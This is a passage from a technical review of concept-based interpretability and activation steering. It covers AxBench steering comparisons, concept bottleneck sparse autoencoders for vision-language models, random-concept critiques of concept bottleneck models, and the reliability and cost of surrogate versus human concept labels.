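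The detection test includes some deliberately difficult examples that lack the concept but use a related word in another sense. For a concept about river banks, such an example might be a text about borrowing money from a bank. In the steering test, the model responded to ten general instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half to score the method.

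The table gives averages over the models and layers. Detection is the AUROC, and steering is the overall score from 0 to 2.

| Method | What it changes | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | Activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | All the weights | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
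| ReFT-r1 | Activations | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by name | Activations | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | Activations | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For the prompting method, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. This method steered better than any other on average. Its lead was much larger on the bigger model, where it scored about 1.07, only a little over half of the maximum.

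Difference-in-means steered better than the SAE, though by less than the averages might suggest. When the methods were compared concept by concept, with ties counted as half a win, its win rate against the SAE was 58.7%. The rate for ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, was 81.8%. Stronger steering always made the responses follow the instruction less well. In the earlier layers, steering past a certain strength also made the concept itself less evident.

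The detection results are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. A method can therefore pass much of the test by noticing vocabulary. The SAE's 0.695 also looks worse next to that score. Wu and colleagues partly blame the SAE's low score on the automatic names, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

### Why a good reading can steer badly

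The linear probe is among the best methods for detecting concepts but close to the worst for steering. Similarly, picking the SAE feature that best detects the concept, instead of the one whose name matches it, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

For example, suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activations when it is present, and an unrelated property adds varying amounts of (1, 1). The best probe is (1, −1), because its reading rises by 1 with the concept and doesn't respond to the unrelated property. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second activation, which the concept never affects. Difference-in-means finds (1, 0), provided that the unrelated property is equally common in examples with and without the concept. Both directions can detect the concept, but only (1, 0) reproduces its effect on the activations.

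Even (1, 0) won't change the output if the later layers don't use it, which is the problem that untuned classifiers had with chest X-rays. ReFT-r1 addresses this by training a single direction for both detection and steering. It uses the direction to measure the concept in the activations, adds the same direction in proportion to the strongest measurements, and adjusts the direction until the steered model assigns a high probability to the example responses. The model's weights stay fixed, as they do for difference-in-means. ReFT-r1's steering score is more than twice that of difference-in-means, and its detection score is almost as high.

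### A reply in defence of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the AxBench results understate how well SAEs work because the features had poor names. They named features using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active and used this share to predict the post's tags. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs in each forum, considering only tags with at least 50 posts.

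On the larger Gemma model, the features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, mainly at following the instruction and writing fluently, because the gap in ratings for including the concept had mostly closed. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

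The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it seems because LoRA's score comes from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the AxBench concepts, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher with them too.

Their pipeline also estimated each feature's effect on the output, but leaving out this step made only a modest difference. Features that matched a tag well usually controlled it too. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features by detection didn't help. One difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches across all features and tags, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list. Like Wu and colleagues, someone who wants to steer a particular concept needs a feature for it, and the SAE may not have a good one.

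Both papers use a language model to rate the responses, which is a weakness. Jørgensen and Hansen found several texts that plainly included the concept but got a concept rating of 0. Danish students in a small trial tended to give somewhat higher ratings than the model, but there was no clear sign that the model favoured one method over another.

### Scoring features in a vision-language model

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured reading and control separately for each of an SAE's 65,536 features. They studied LLaVA, a VLM in which a CLIP image encoder passes its activations to a language model that writes the answer. They trained the SAE on the encoder's activations for ImageNet photographs. Changing a feature changes the image information that the language model receives, but not the weights of either part.

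Their interpretability score comes from CLIP-Dissect, a tool that records a feature's activations over many images and compares them with CLIP's scores for each phrase on a list over the same images. The tool names the feature after the phrase whose scores are most similar to its activations, and that similarity is the interpretability score.

The steerability score measures how close LLaVA's answer is in meaning to a feature's name when that feature is set to a high value. LLaVA is given a blank white image and asked what it shows, in exactly one word. It answered "bread" when the feature named "bread" was set high, and "cookie" when the feature was "chocolate syrup".

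They divided the features into four groups, using the average of each score as the cut-off:

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Only 18.8% of the features are above average on both scores, but the share depends on the cut-off. When Kulkarni and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above the average for CLIP's own activations, 29.1% of the features met both cut-offs.

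The interpretability and steerability scores are only weakly related. In the table, 38.7% of the features are above average in interpretability and 43.9% in steerability. If the scores were unrelated, about 17% of the features would be above average on both, which is close to the actual 18.8%. A clear meaning is therefore a poor predictor of whether a feature will control the output. Wrong names may be part of the reason, since a misnamed feature gets a low steerability score even if it changes the answer consistently.

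### Concepts that the dictionary lacks

A user may also want a concept that has no feature. Kulkarni and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to match features with phrases from several lists. It found at least one feature for 96.3% of the 1,197 phrases on a list of basic visual concepts, but for only 72.8% of the 4,729 ImageNet concepts from VLG-CBM and 28.0% of the 20,000 most common English words.

The ImageNet result is surprising because the SAE was trained on ImageNet photographs and had about 14 features for every phrase on that list. But the result may overstate the gap. CLIP-Dissect gives each feature only its best-matching phrase, so a phrase can go unmatched because a near-synonym fits slightly better. Many common English words also don't name anything visible.

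### Pruning features and adding the user's own

Kulkarni and colleagues address both problems with a concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE). They add up each feature's two scores and delete all but the best 30,000 features. Deleting features makes the rebuilt activations less accurate, because even features with no clear meaning help reproduce the original activations.

They then add a small concept autoencoder beside the remaining features, which stay frozen. Its encoder gives a score to each concept that the user has asked for and the remaining features lack, about 2,170 in the main experiment. Its decoder turns the five highest scores back into activations. The full model rebuilds the activations as

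$$\hat v = D'z' + b + D_c\,\text{top}_5(c)$$

where *z′* holds the remaining SAE features, *c* holds the new concept scores, *D′* and *D_c* are their dictionaries, and *b* is a constant.

Training has three objectives. The first is for the encoder and decoder together to make up for the accuracy lost in pruning. The second is for the encoder to match CLIP's scores for each concept, using the cubed similarity from label-free CBMs, so the method needs no human concept labels. The third passes the rebuilt activations through the encoder again and adjusts only the decoder, so that the encoder can still detect the right concepts. This encourages the decoder to represent concepts in a form that is easy to detect. The third objective raised steerability by 2.9%.

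The table gives the results for LLaVA. The first steering test sets all other features to zero, and the second keeps them at their values for the blank image.

| Features | Interpretability | Steerability, others at zero | Steerability, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Remaining features | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
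| Added concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Finished CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Average steerability was about 27% higher than in the original SAE because weak features were deleted. The 30,000 original features that remain are exactly as steerable as before, and the added concepts slightly lower the average. However, the added concepts let users steer concepts they couldn't before, and they are more steerable than the typical feature of the original SAE. For example, setting the added concept "trees" to a high value made LLaVA answer "trees", although "canine" produced "computer".

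Steerability rose less in the other two models, by about 7% in LLaVA-MORE, which has a different image encoder and language model, and by about 2% in UnCLIP, which generates a new image from an existing one. Kulkarni and colleagues report an average gain of 14.5% over the three models, but they count LLaVA-MORE's gain as 14%, twice the gain calculated from the scores in their table. With 7%, the average is about 12%. Interpretability improved by about 32% on average. This test also favours the added concepts, because CLIP supplied their training targets and a larger version of CLIP judged them. However, interpretability still improved when several other models were used as judges.

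A concept that steers one model may not steer another. Among 1,329 concepts added to both LLaVA and UnCLIP, the correlation between steerability scores in the two models was only 0.06. The two CB-SAEs were trained on different CLIP encoders and layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator.

The steering test is also much easier than AxBench, because a one-word answer about a blank image has no other content to damage. Someone who wants LLaVA to stop reporting a dog in a street photo would also need it to keep describing the street correctly, and none of these scores measure that. The rebuilt activations do preserve most of the information about ordinary images. CLIP classified 73.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly using activations rebuilt by the CB-SAE, compared with 74.1% using those rebuilt by the original SAE.

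*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines chosen and discovered concepts in a similar way for image classifiers. A VLM labels each chosen concept as present or absent, and a second model marks where the concept is in the image. The location could help with cases like the street photograph, but the paper doesn't test the method on models that generate text.

### Language models with a built-in bottleneck

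Concepts can also be built into the language model from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extends the CBM to language models that classify or generate text. An earlier design used GPT-4 to label the concepts in every text, including each new text the model had to classify. The new models don't need another language model for labelling, which makes it practical to train them on datasets of more than 500,000 texts. The paper reports that they classify as accurately as ordinary language models.

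In such a model, a person can set a concept score directly, without searching for a direction. But the bottleneck is part of the model's design, so this isn't a way to steer a model that is already in use. *Concept Layers* (2025) lists further drawbacks: the concepts come from another language model, each bottleneck serves only one task, and it sits at the last layer. A change at that layer can't affect how earlier layers process the current token, and during text generation it can affect later tokens only through the words already written.

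### Concepts learned from a model's behaviour

All the methods above need either a name for the concept or a way to name it afterwards. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues use differences in a language model's behaviour to look for concepts in its activations. In their example, a model reads a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants its prediction depends on the person's gender. This gives four classes of behaviour, which researchers can find by grouping the model's output probabilities, without labelling occupation or gender.

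The method adds a small layer that turns the activations into a few numbers, two in this case. These numbers must predict the class of behaviour, and for certain pairs of classes, some examples must differ in only one of the numbers. For accountants, changing only the gender changes the answer, so one number should end up representing gender and the other occupation. Goyal and colleagues prove that the method finds the true concepts, apart from their order and scale, if every concept is the single difference between some pair of classes and the behaviour depends log-linearly on the concepts.

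On real biographies with Llama-3.1-8B, the method reached a disentanglement score of 0.86, where 1 means each number tracks only one concept. Without the second requirement, the score was 0.05, even though the numbers predicted the behaviour fairly well. The two SAE features that best predicted the behaviour scored 0.49 at the best layer. Choosing SAE features with knowledge of the true concepts raised this to 0.76.

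However, the researchers simulated the salary answers to fit the assumptions, and the SAE was not trained on the behaviour. In a more realistic test, they applied the method to Llama's refusals of harmful requests. It found two numbers that they interpret as harmfulness and topic, but they had no true values to check these against.

Goyal and colleagues use the method only to read concepts and leave steering to future work, so it isn't known whether changing the "harmfulness" number would change what Llama refuses. It might not, since the linear probes in AxBench detected concepts almost perfectly but barely worked for steering.

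## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

A birdwatcher who corrects a model's "yellow belly" score is relying on that score to track yellow bellies. Most papers support this only indirectly, by showing that the finished model classifies accurately. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested how strong this evidence is by building post-hoc CBMs with meaningless concepts, each a random direction in the backbone's activations. They trained only the head.

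On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions until it approached that of the backbone without a bottleneck. Models with real concepts, taken from a labelled image dataset, ConceptNet or GPT-3, did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions. Results on CIFAR-10, CUB and a synthetic dataset were similar. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* cites a 2023 study that got similar accuracy after replacing the concepts with random words.

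### Why random directions work

The three photographs from the section on discovery had the activations (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 2). The third number is always the sum of the other two, so the first (*x*, the amount of yellow belly) and the second (*y*, the amount of black crown) hold all the information. Now draw two directions at random, say (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 1, 2), and call them "yellow belly" and "black crown". The concept scores are

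- "yellow belly": *c*₁ = 2*x* − *y*
- "black crown": *c*₂ = *x* + 3*y*

Both names are wrong, but a head can recover the original amounts, because *x* = (3*c*₁ + *c*₂)/7 and *y* = (2*c*₂ − *c*₁)/7. If the original network scores species A as 3*x* + *y*, a head on the random scores can get the same result by computing (8*c*₁ + 5*c*₂)/7. For the third photograph, the random scores are 1 and 4, so species A scores 28/7 = 4, as before.

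The wrong names do matter once someone makes a correction. If the birdwatcher decides that the belly in the third photograph isn't yellow and sets "yellow belly" to 0, the head behaves as if *x* were 0.57 and *y* were 1.14, so the correction removes less than half of the yellow belly and adds some black crown.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose the *d* activations *a* always lie in a flat space of only *m* dimensions, so that *a* = *Uz* for some list *z* of *m* numbers. Let *P* be a random matrix with *K* rows, one for each concept. The concept scores are *c* = *Pa* = *PUz*. If *K* is at least *m*, then *PU* almost certainly has a left inverse, written (*PU*)†, and

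$$a = U(PU)^\dagger c$$

The head can therefore recover the activations and then apply the original network's weights. Both steps are linear, so a single linear layer can do them together.

Real activations don't lie exactly in a flat space, but the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma makes a similar result likely. For any *n* points and any ε between 0 and 1, a suitably scaled random projection to about log(*n*)/ε² dimensions will very probably keep every squared distance between the points within a factor of 1 ± ε. Images that were far apart stay far apart, so a head can still distinguish their classes. In a version for curved surfaces, the number of random directions needed grows in proportion to the surface's own dimension *m*, but only with the logarithm of *d*. If a backbone has thousands of activations that vary together in a few dozen ways, far fewer random concepts than activations might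 be enough.

The lemma leaves out the constants, so it can't predict how many concepts a particular backbone needs. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measured how well a linear decoder could rebuild the activations from the random scores. As they added directions, the error fell steadily and accuracy rose.

### Limiting the number of concepts

To undo a random mixture, the head must combine many scores. In the example, identifying a species only by its yellow belly takes one weight if the belly score is genuine, but two if the scores are random (3/7 and 1/7). With hundreds of random concepts, the head may need hundreds of weights for every class. Limiting how many concepts it can use makes the mixture harder to undo.

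The number of effective concepts (NEC), which Srivastava and colleagues introduced with VLG-CBM, is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{y=1}^{C}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[W_{yj} \neq 0\big]$$

Here *C* is the number of classes and *W* holds the head's weights. If one class uses three concepts and another uses seven, the NEC is 5.

NCC, the measure used for Mechanistic CBM, counts contributions to individual predictions instead of weights, so a head with an NEC of 100 can have an NCC of only 3. NCC is closer to the number of concepts a person needs to check for a given image.

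A limit weakens the effect of random concepts but doesn't remove it. The random concept layer that scored 68.9% on CUB had an NEC of 5. Its backbone had already learned to separate the 200 species, so even a few random mixtures of its activations probably carry a lot of information about them. Neither measure tests whether the names are correct, so a model can have a low NEC and still have five misnamed concepts per class.

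*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* tries to make accuracy depend on how relevant the concepts are. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so a linear concept layer followed by a linear head may amount to an ordinary classifier on the activations. The paper therefore puts a non-linear layer between them. However, the reconstruction argument still works if the non-linear function is invertible and the head is flexible enough to undo it, so the remedy depends on keeping the head simple. The paper also proposes an entropy-based measure of how well a concept set suits a dataset.

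### Concepts learned from the wrong images

Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that researchers have to examine the concept scores directly. They call a concept layer faithful if its average error against the true concept labels on the task's images is as low as possible. Faithfulness does not rule out leakage, because a score can track its concept well and still carry extra information about the answer.

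One cause of unfaithful concepts is learning them from images unlike those of the task. A post-hoc CBM might learn "striped" from photographs of fabric and then have to recognise stripes on birds. "Striped" means the same thing in both cases, but the activations differ. This is called covariate shift. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from earlier work on transferring models between datasets:

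$$J_{\text{task}} \;\le\; J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda$$

*J* is the average absolute error of the concept scores. It is computed on the task's images on the left and on the auxiliary images (the ones used to learn the concepts) on the right. The divergence *d̂* measures how different the two sets of images are. Ω allows for the limited number of examples, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single concept layer can reach on both sets.

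To estimate the divergence, they train a domain classifier, which looks at a set of activations and guesses which dataset the image came from. If it is wrong for a share ε of new images, then

$$\hat d \approx 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

The divergence is 0 if the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 if it is never wrong (ε = 0). The estimate doesn't require concept labels for the task, so it can be used when people turn to auxiliary data because they lack those labels.

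The bound is often too loose to be a useful guarantee. If ε is 0.1, half the divergence is already 0.8, and the error of a yes-or-no concept can't exceed 1. The argument also relies on λ being negligible because the concept's meaning doesn't change, but λ is negligible only if one linear layer can fit both sets of images.

The divergence works better as a way of comparing datasets. On synthetic images, its correlation with the loss of concept accuracy between datasets was above 0.9. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the test with CUB and Broden, a large collection of images with labelled objects, parts and textures, and found a correlation above 0.85. That test covers only two datasets, and they trained each probe on images with the concept from one dataset and images without it from the other. A probe could therefore do well in training just by telling birds from Broden images, which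 probably makes the shift more harmful than it would be if both kinds of examples came from Broden.

### Random and systematic labelling errors

Surrogate labels avoid covariate shift because a VLM can label the task's own images. But the VLM makes mistakes, and their effect depends on whether they follow a pattern.

Suppose a backbone has one activation for boats and one for water, each 1 if the thing is present and −1 if it is absent. The four kinds of photograph below are equally common, and the VLM labels a photograph "boat" whenever it contains water.

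| Photograph | Boat activation | Water activation | True label for "boat" | VLM's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boat on land | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Water alone | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A linear probe fitted to the true labels by least squares gives the boat activation a weight of 1 and the water activation a weight of 0. Fitted to the VLM's labels, it gives each a weight of 0.5 and adds a constant of 0.5. Water alone then gets the same "boat" score, 0.5, as a boat on land. Labeling more photographs with the VLM won't help, because it will repeat the mistake.

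Suppose a different VLM mislabels a random quarter of each kind of photograph. It makes as many mistakes as the first VLM, because a quarter of the photographs show water alone. But its labels average 0.5 for photographs with a boat and −0.5 for those without, whether or not there is water. With enough photographs, the probe gives the boat activation a weight of 0.5 and the water activation a weight of 0. The scores are half as large as they should be, but still positive for every photograph with a boat and negative for the rest.

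Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a general condition from the gradient of the loss. Write *c* for the true label, *c̃* for the surrogate label, *ĉ* for the predicted score and *a*ⱼ for one of the backbone's activations. With the usual losses for a linear concept layer, training on surrogate labels stops when the average of (*ĉ* − *c̃*)*a*ⱼ is zero for every activation. At that point, the gradient for the true labels is proportional to

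$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - c)\,a_j\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - \tilde c)\,a_j\big]}_{=\,0} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\,a_j\big]$$

The remaining term is the average of the labelling error times the activation. If this average is zero for every activation, training on the true labels would have stopped at the same weights; otherwise, it would have led to different ones. In the boat example, the VLM's only error is +2 on water alone, so the average for the water activation is 2/4 = 0.5. For the random mistakes, the average is zero.

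Random flips of yes-or-no labels don't fully satisfy the condition. A flip can only lower a "present" label or raise an "absent" one, so the errors are correlated with the boat activation, which is why the scores shrink by half. The probe still finds the right direction in this example, which is enough for the yes-or-no answers to be right. Errors cancel exactly if they are too high as often as too low for every kind of image, which is possible for continuous scores such as CLIP's similarities.

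The researchers then measured the correlation between labelling errors and activations for three models: CLIP, Grounding DINO (the object detector in VLG-CBM) and DINOv3, a newer image model that can also match images with text. All three models' errors correlated significantly with the backbone's activations, both on synthetic shapes and on the first 50 CUB concepts. Randomly flipping 40% of the true labels produced no such correlation. This supports the claim that VLMs make systematic mistakes, but the check can't be used when true labels are unavailable, because calculating the correlation requires them.

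### A test with a known rule

The clearest evidence comes from Elements, a synthetic dataset. Each image in the task shows one object, such as a red striped square, and belongs to one of 36 classes. Since the researchers know exactly how shape, colour and texture determine the class, they could try two heads on the same concept scores, the usual trained head and a fixed head that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. The fixed head should be just as accurate as the trained one if the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

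In the first four rows of the table, the concept layer was trained with true labels, but on image sets other than the task's. In the other rows, it was trained on the task's own images with imperfect labels. All figures are accuracies.

| What the concept layer learned from | Concepts on task images | Classes, trained head | Classes, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
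| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Very different images, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP's labels (label-free CBM) | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3's labels (label-free CBM) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO's labels (VLG-CBM) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

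The trained head is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show how the concept layers differ. With VLG-CBM's scores, the correct rule gets 4% of the classes right, compared with about 3% for guessing. The head must therefore have learned to use scores whose meanings differ from their names. A person correcting such a model would supply values that do match the names, and there is no reason to expect the head to respond to them sensibly.

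The result for random noise fits the theory well, because the correct rule reached 98% even though a quarter of the labels were wrong. But accurate labels aren't enough. With the very different images, the concept layer was 98% accurate on the images it learned from, but the correct rule reached only 21% on the task.

The share of correct concepts is also an unreliable guide. VLG-CBM got 85% of them right, but most concepts are absent from any one image, so predicting "absent" nearly every time is usually correct. In the second row, only 70% of the concepts were right, but the rule worked almost perfectly. The scores may have been in the right order but shifted upward, so that too many passed the cut-off for "present".

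Two of the proposed measures of faithfulness also did poorly here. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared each learned direction with the true one by cosine similarity. The similarity was only 0.02 for both the model trained on noisy labels and VLG-CBM, although one was nearly perfect with the correct rule and the other nearly useless. They also suggest ranking VLMs by the average correlation between their errors and the activations, where lower is better. This correlation is 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Grounding DINO ranks slightly ahead despite having by far the worst result under the correct rule.

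VLG-CBM's failure is due more to this combination of detector and images than to the method in general. Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, and it often missed geometric shapes on a white background, though it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. It does far better on photographs of birds. But the test shows that the trained head gives little warning when a labelling model can't handle the images.

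### Surrogate labels against human labels

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared surrogate labels with the labels that come with three datasets. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object. CelebA contains celebrity photographs with 39 concepts, such as "bangs" and "wearing lipstick", and the task is to predict gender. The third dataset was CUB, with its usual 112 concepts. All the models used the dataset's own concept list, so the comparison tests the labels rather than the choice of concepts.

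Precision is the share of the concepts reported by the VLM that are present, and recall is the share of the concepts present that the VLM reports. The table gives precision, then recall, averaged over the concepts. LLaVA here is LLaVA-Phi3, a small version of the VLM, which answered a yes-or-no question about each concept.

| Labelling model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
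| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No model is reliable on all three datasets. The results for Shapes3D are the most striking, because its concepts, such as "red wall" and "cube shaped object", must have appeared many times in the VLMs' training data. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial look of the scenes explains the results, much as with Grounding DINO on Elements. CLIP had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers used true labels to fit a cut-off for each concept's similarity scores, which someone without labels couldn't do.

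The high scores on CUB may overstate how well the models detect concepts in the photographs. The LLaVA prompt, given in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), begins by naming the image's class. CUB's voted labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a VLM told the species could match many of them without using the photograph. Grounding DINO's scores may have a similar problem, because the original VLG-CBM recipe has it search only for the phrases listed for the image's class. If Debole and colleagues kept that step but took each class's list from the dataset's labels, the precision of 0.97 would be much less surprising.

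They then trained models on these labels, and an ordinary CBM on the human labels. For each dataset, the next table shows the F1 score for the final answer, which combines precision and recall, and the AUROC for the concepts.

| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CBM with LLaVA's labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
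| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On CUB, the label-free CBM identifies species about as well as the CBM with human labels (0.68 against 0.69), but its concept scores are far worse (0.25 against 0.91). On CelebA, every model with surrogate labels predicts gender at least as well as the CBM with human labels but has worse concepts. Among the models with surrogate labels, only VLG-CBM on CUB has concepts nearly as good as those learned from human labels.

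The absolute concept AUROC values are hard to take literally. Guessing should give 0.5, so a value of 0.25 would mean that examples without a concept tend to score higher for it than examples with it, which is odd for so many models at once. It is safer to use the values only to compare models, and the gaps are large enough for that.

Debole and colleagues also measured whether the concept scores were entangled, meaning that one concept's score also depends on other concepts. They trained a second model to predict each true concept from all the learned scores, then checked whether each score mattered for only one concept. The CBM with human labels did best on all three datasets, with a disentanglement score between 0.74 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The models with surrogate labels scored between 0.18 and 0.39, apart from VLG-CBM on CUB, which reached 0.60. In the label-free CBM and LaBo,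 "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" were among the most entangled concepts on CelebA. Correcting "goatee" in either model replaces a score that also carried information about other parts of the face.

Across the paper's 75 trained models, the rank correlation between concept AUROC and disentanglement was 0.86, although its abstract says that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. Someone who checks concept accuracy on a few labelled images therefore also learns a good deal about entanglement. A fourth measure, for leakage, was unrelated to entanglement and varied a lot between datasets.

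The length of the concept list also matters. These models did worse on CUB than in their original papers, which used longer lists (370 concepts for the label-free CBM, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo). Debole and colleagues suggest that longer lists let more information about the answer through the bottleneck, as we would expect from the argument about random directions. Some of the accuracy reported for long lists may therefore have little to do with the concepts on them.

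### Will better labelling models solve the problem?

These results may soon be out of date. CLIP dates from 2021, and Debole and colleagues chose LLaVA-Phi3 partly because it was cheap to run. They didn't test larger VLMs because of the cost, and they accept that waiting for better models is a natural solution. The best current models can very likely recognise a red wall, so the Shapes3D results in particular are probably a poor guide to what those models can do.

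Newer models gave better labels than older ones on some measures and datasets but not others. On Elements, accuracy under the correct rule was 78% with DINOv3's labels and 54% with CLIP's, but the share of correct concepts was nearly the same. LLaVA's labels were better than CLIP's on CelebA but worse on Shapes3D.

Mechanistic CBM relies on a much stronger model, GPT-4.1, and its procedure avoids some sources of systematic error. It spreads the images for each concept across the classes, so the labels are less likely to favour one class. As in the naming step, half of the inactive images are look-alikes, so GPT-4.1 has to make fine distinctions. To save money, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* has it label 25 images at a time in a grid, which lowers accuracy slightly. Each request also includes the 25 images that activate the feature most. These examples clarify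 the task, but they also let GPT-4.1 judge by resemblance to them instead of by the words. The labels for "black mask across eyes" could then start to cover any dark head again, which relabelling was meant to prevent.

Strong VLMs can also check names after training. *CFM* (2026), which presents a general-purpose set of named visual concepts, has GPT-5-mini judge whether each of the top ten concepts for an everyday photograph is present in it. The baseline is ten concepts drawn at random from the same list, because a list full of common things like "person" would often be right by luck. CFM's concepts beat this baseline by 42.8 percentage points, a larger margin than for the other methods tested. The check finds concepts that the model reports wrongly but not ones that it misses. The judge may also share the mistakes of the VLM that supplied the names.

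Better models will make fewer errors, but the boat example shows why the number of errors isn't enough to judge their labels. Suppose an improved VLM labels 99% of chest X-rays correctly for "fluid in the lung", and all its remaining mistakes are on patients with a chest drain, a tube that removes the fluid. Its labels would still train the concept layer to treat the drain as fluid. A radiologist could discover this by labeling a small sample of X-rays with and without drains, but checking against a second VLM with the same bias would miss it.

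## How many human labels are needed, and what do labels cost?

People will still have to supply some labels however good labelling models become, if only to find the models' mistakes. Labelling the roughly 4,800 training photographs of CUB for 112 concepts takes 537,600 yes-or-no judgements, or about 747 hours at five seconds each. Labelling only 340 of the photographs takes 38,080 judgements, or about 53 hours.

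Such totals can overstate the effort of labelling. The 42 concepts of Shapes3D are the possible values of five properties, such as an object's shape, so a person makes five choices per image rather than 42. In the usual version of CUB, every bird of a species has the same labels. Someone who knows birds could therefore label all 200 species with 22,400 judgements, fewer than it takes to label the 340 photographs one by one.

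Labelling inputs is only part of the cost. Somebody also has to choose the concepts, or pay for a language model to name the ones that an SAE finds. If a model does the labelling, running it costs money, and a person should check a sample of its labels. Saving on one of these costs often means spending more on another. For example, Mechanistic CBM needs no human labels, but its users pay for every name and label that GPT-4.1 produces.

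The smallest labelled set so far held 50 synthetic examples, but real images have needed more.

### Spreading a few labels to similar images

*Concepts Worth Having*, by Debole and colleagues, introduces VH-CBM, which combines a VLM with a few hundred labelled images. It uses the VLM only for its image vectors, not to judge whether a concept is present. CLIP may misjudge whether a particular bird has a yellow belly, but it still tends to place similar birds close together, so a person's label for one bird is evidence about its neighbours.

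A Gaussian process (GP) turns this idea into a calculation. It starts from a similarity between any two images, with vectors *z* and *z′*:

$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

Training sets α and ρ, and a smaller ρ makes the similarity fall faster with distance. Let *y* list the known labels, with 1 for present and −1 for absent. Let *K* hold the similarities among the labelled images, and *k* those between a new image and each labelled one. The simplest kind of GP, which treats the labels as exact, gives the new image a score μ and a variance σ²:

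$$\mu = k^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2 = \alpha^2 - k^\top K^{-1} k$$

Suppose α and ρ are both 1, and the only labelled photograph shows a yellow belly. A photograph at a distance of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.88 to it, so its score is 0.88 and its variance is 0.22. At a distance of 2, the score is 0.14 and the variance is 0.98, almost the same as with no labels.

VH-CBM uses a more elaborate GP that gives each value of a property its own score and treats evidence for one value, such as a red wall, as evidence against the others. A linear head then learns to predict the class from the scores. This step needs class labels for the whole training set, but no additional concept labels.

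### Results with 340 images' worth of labels

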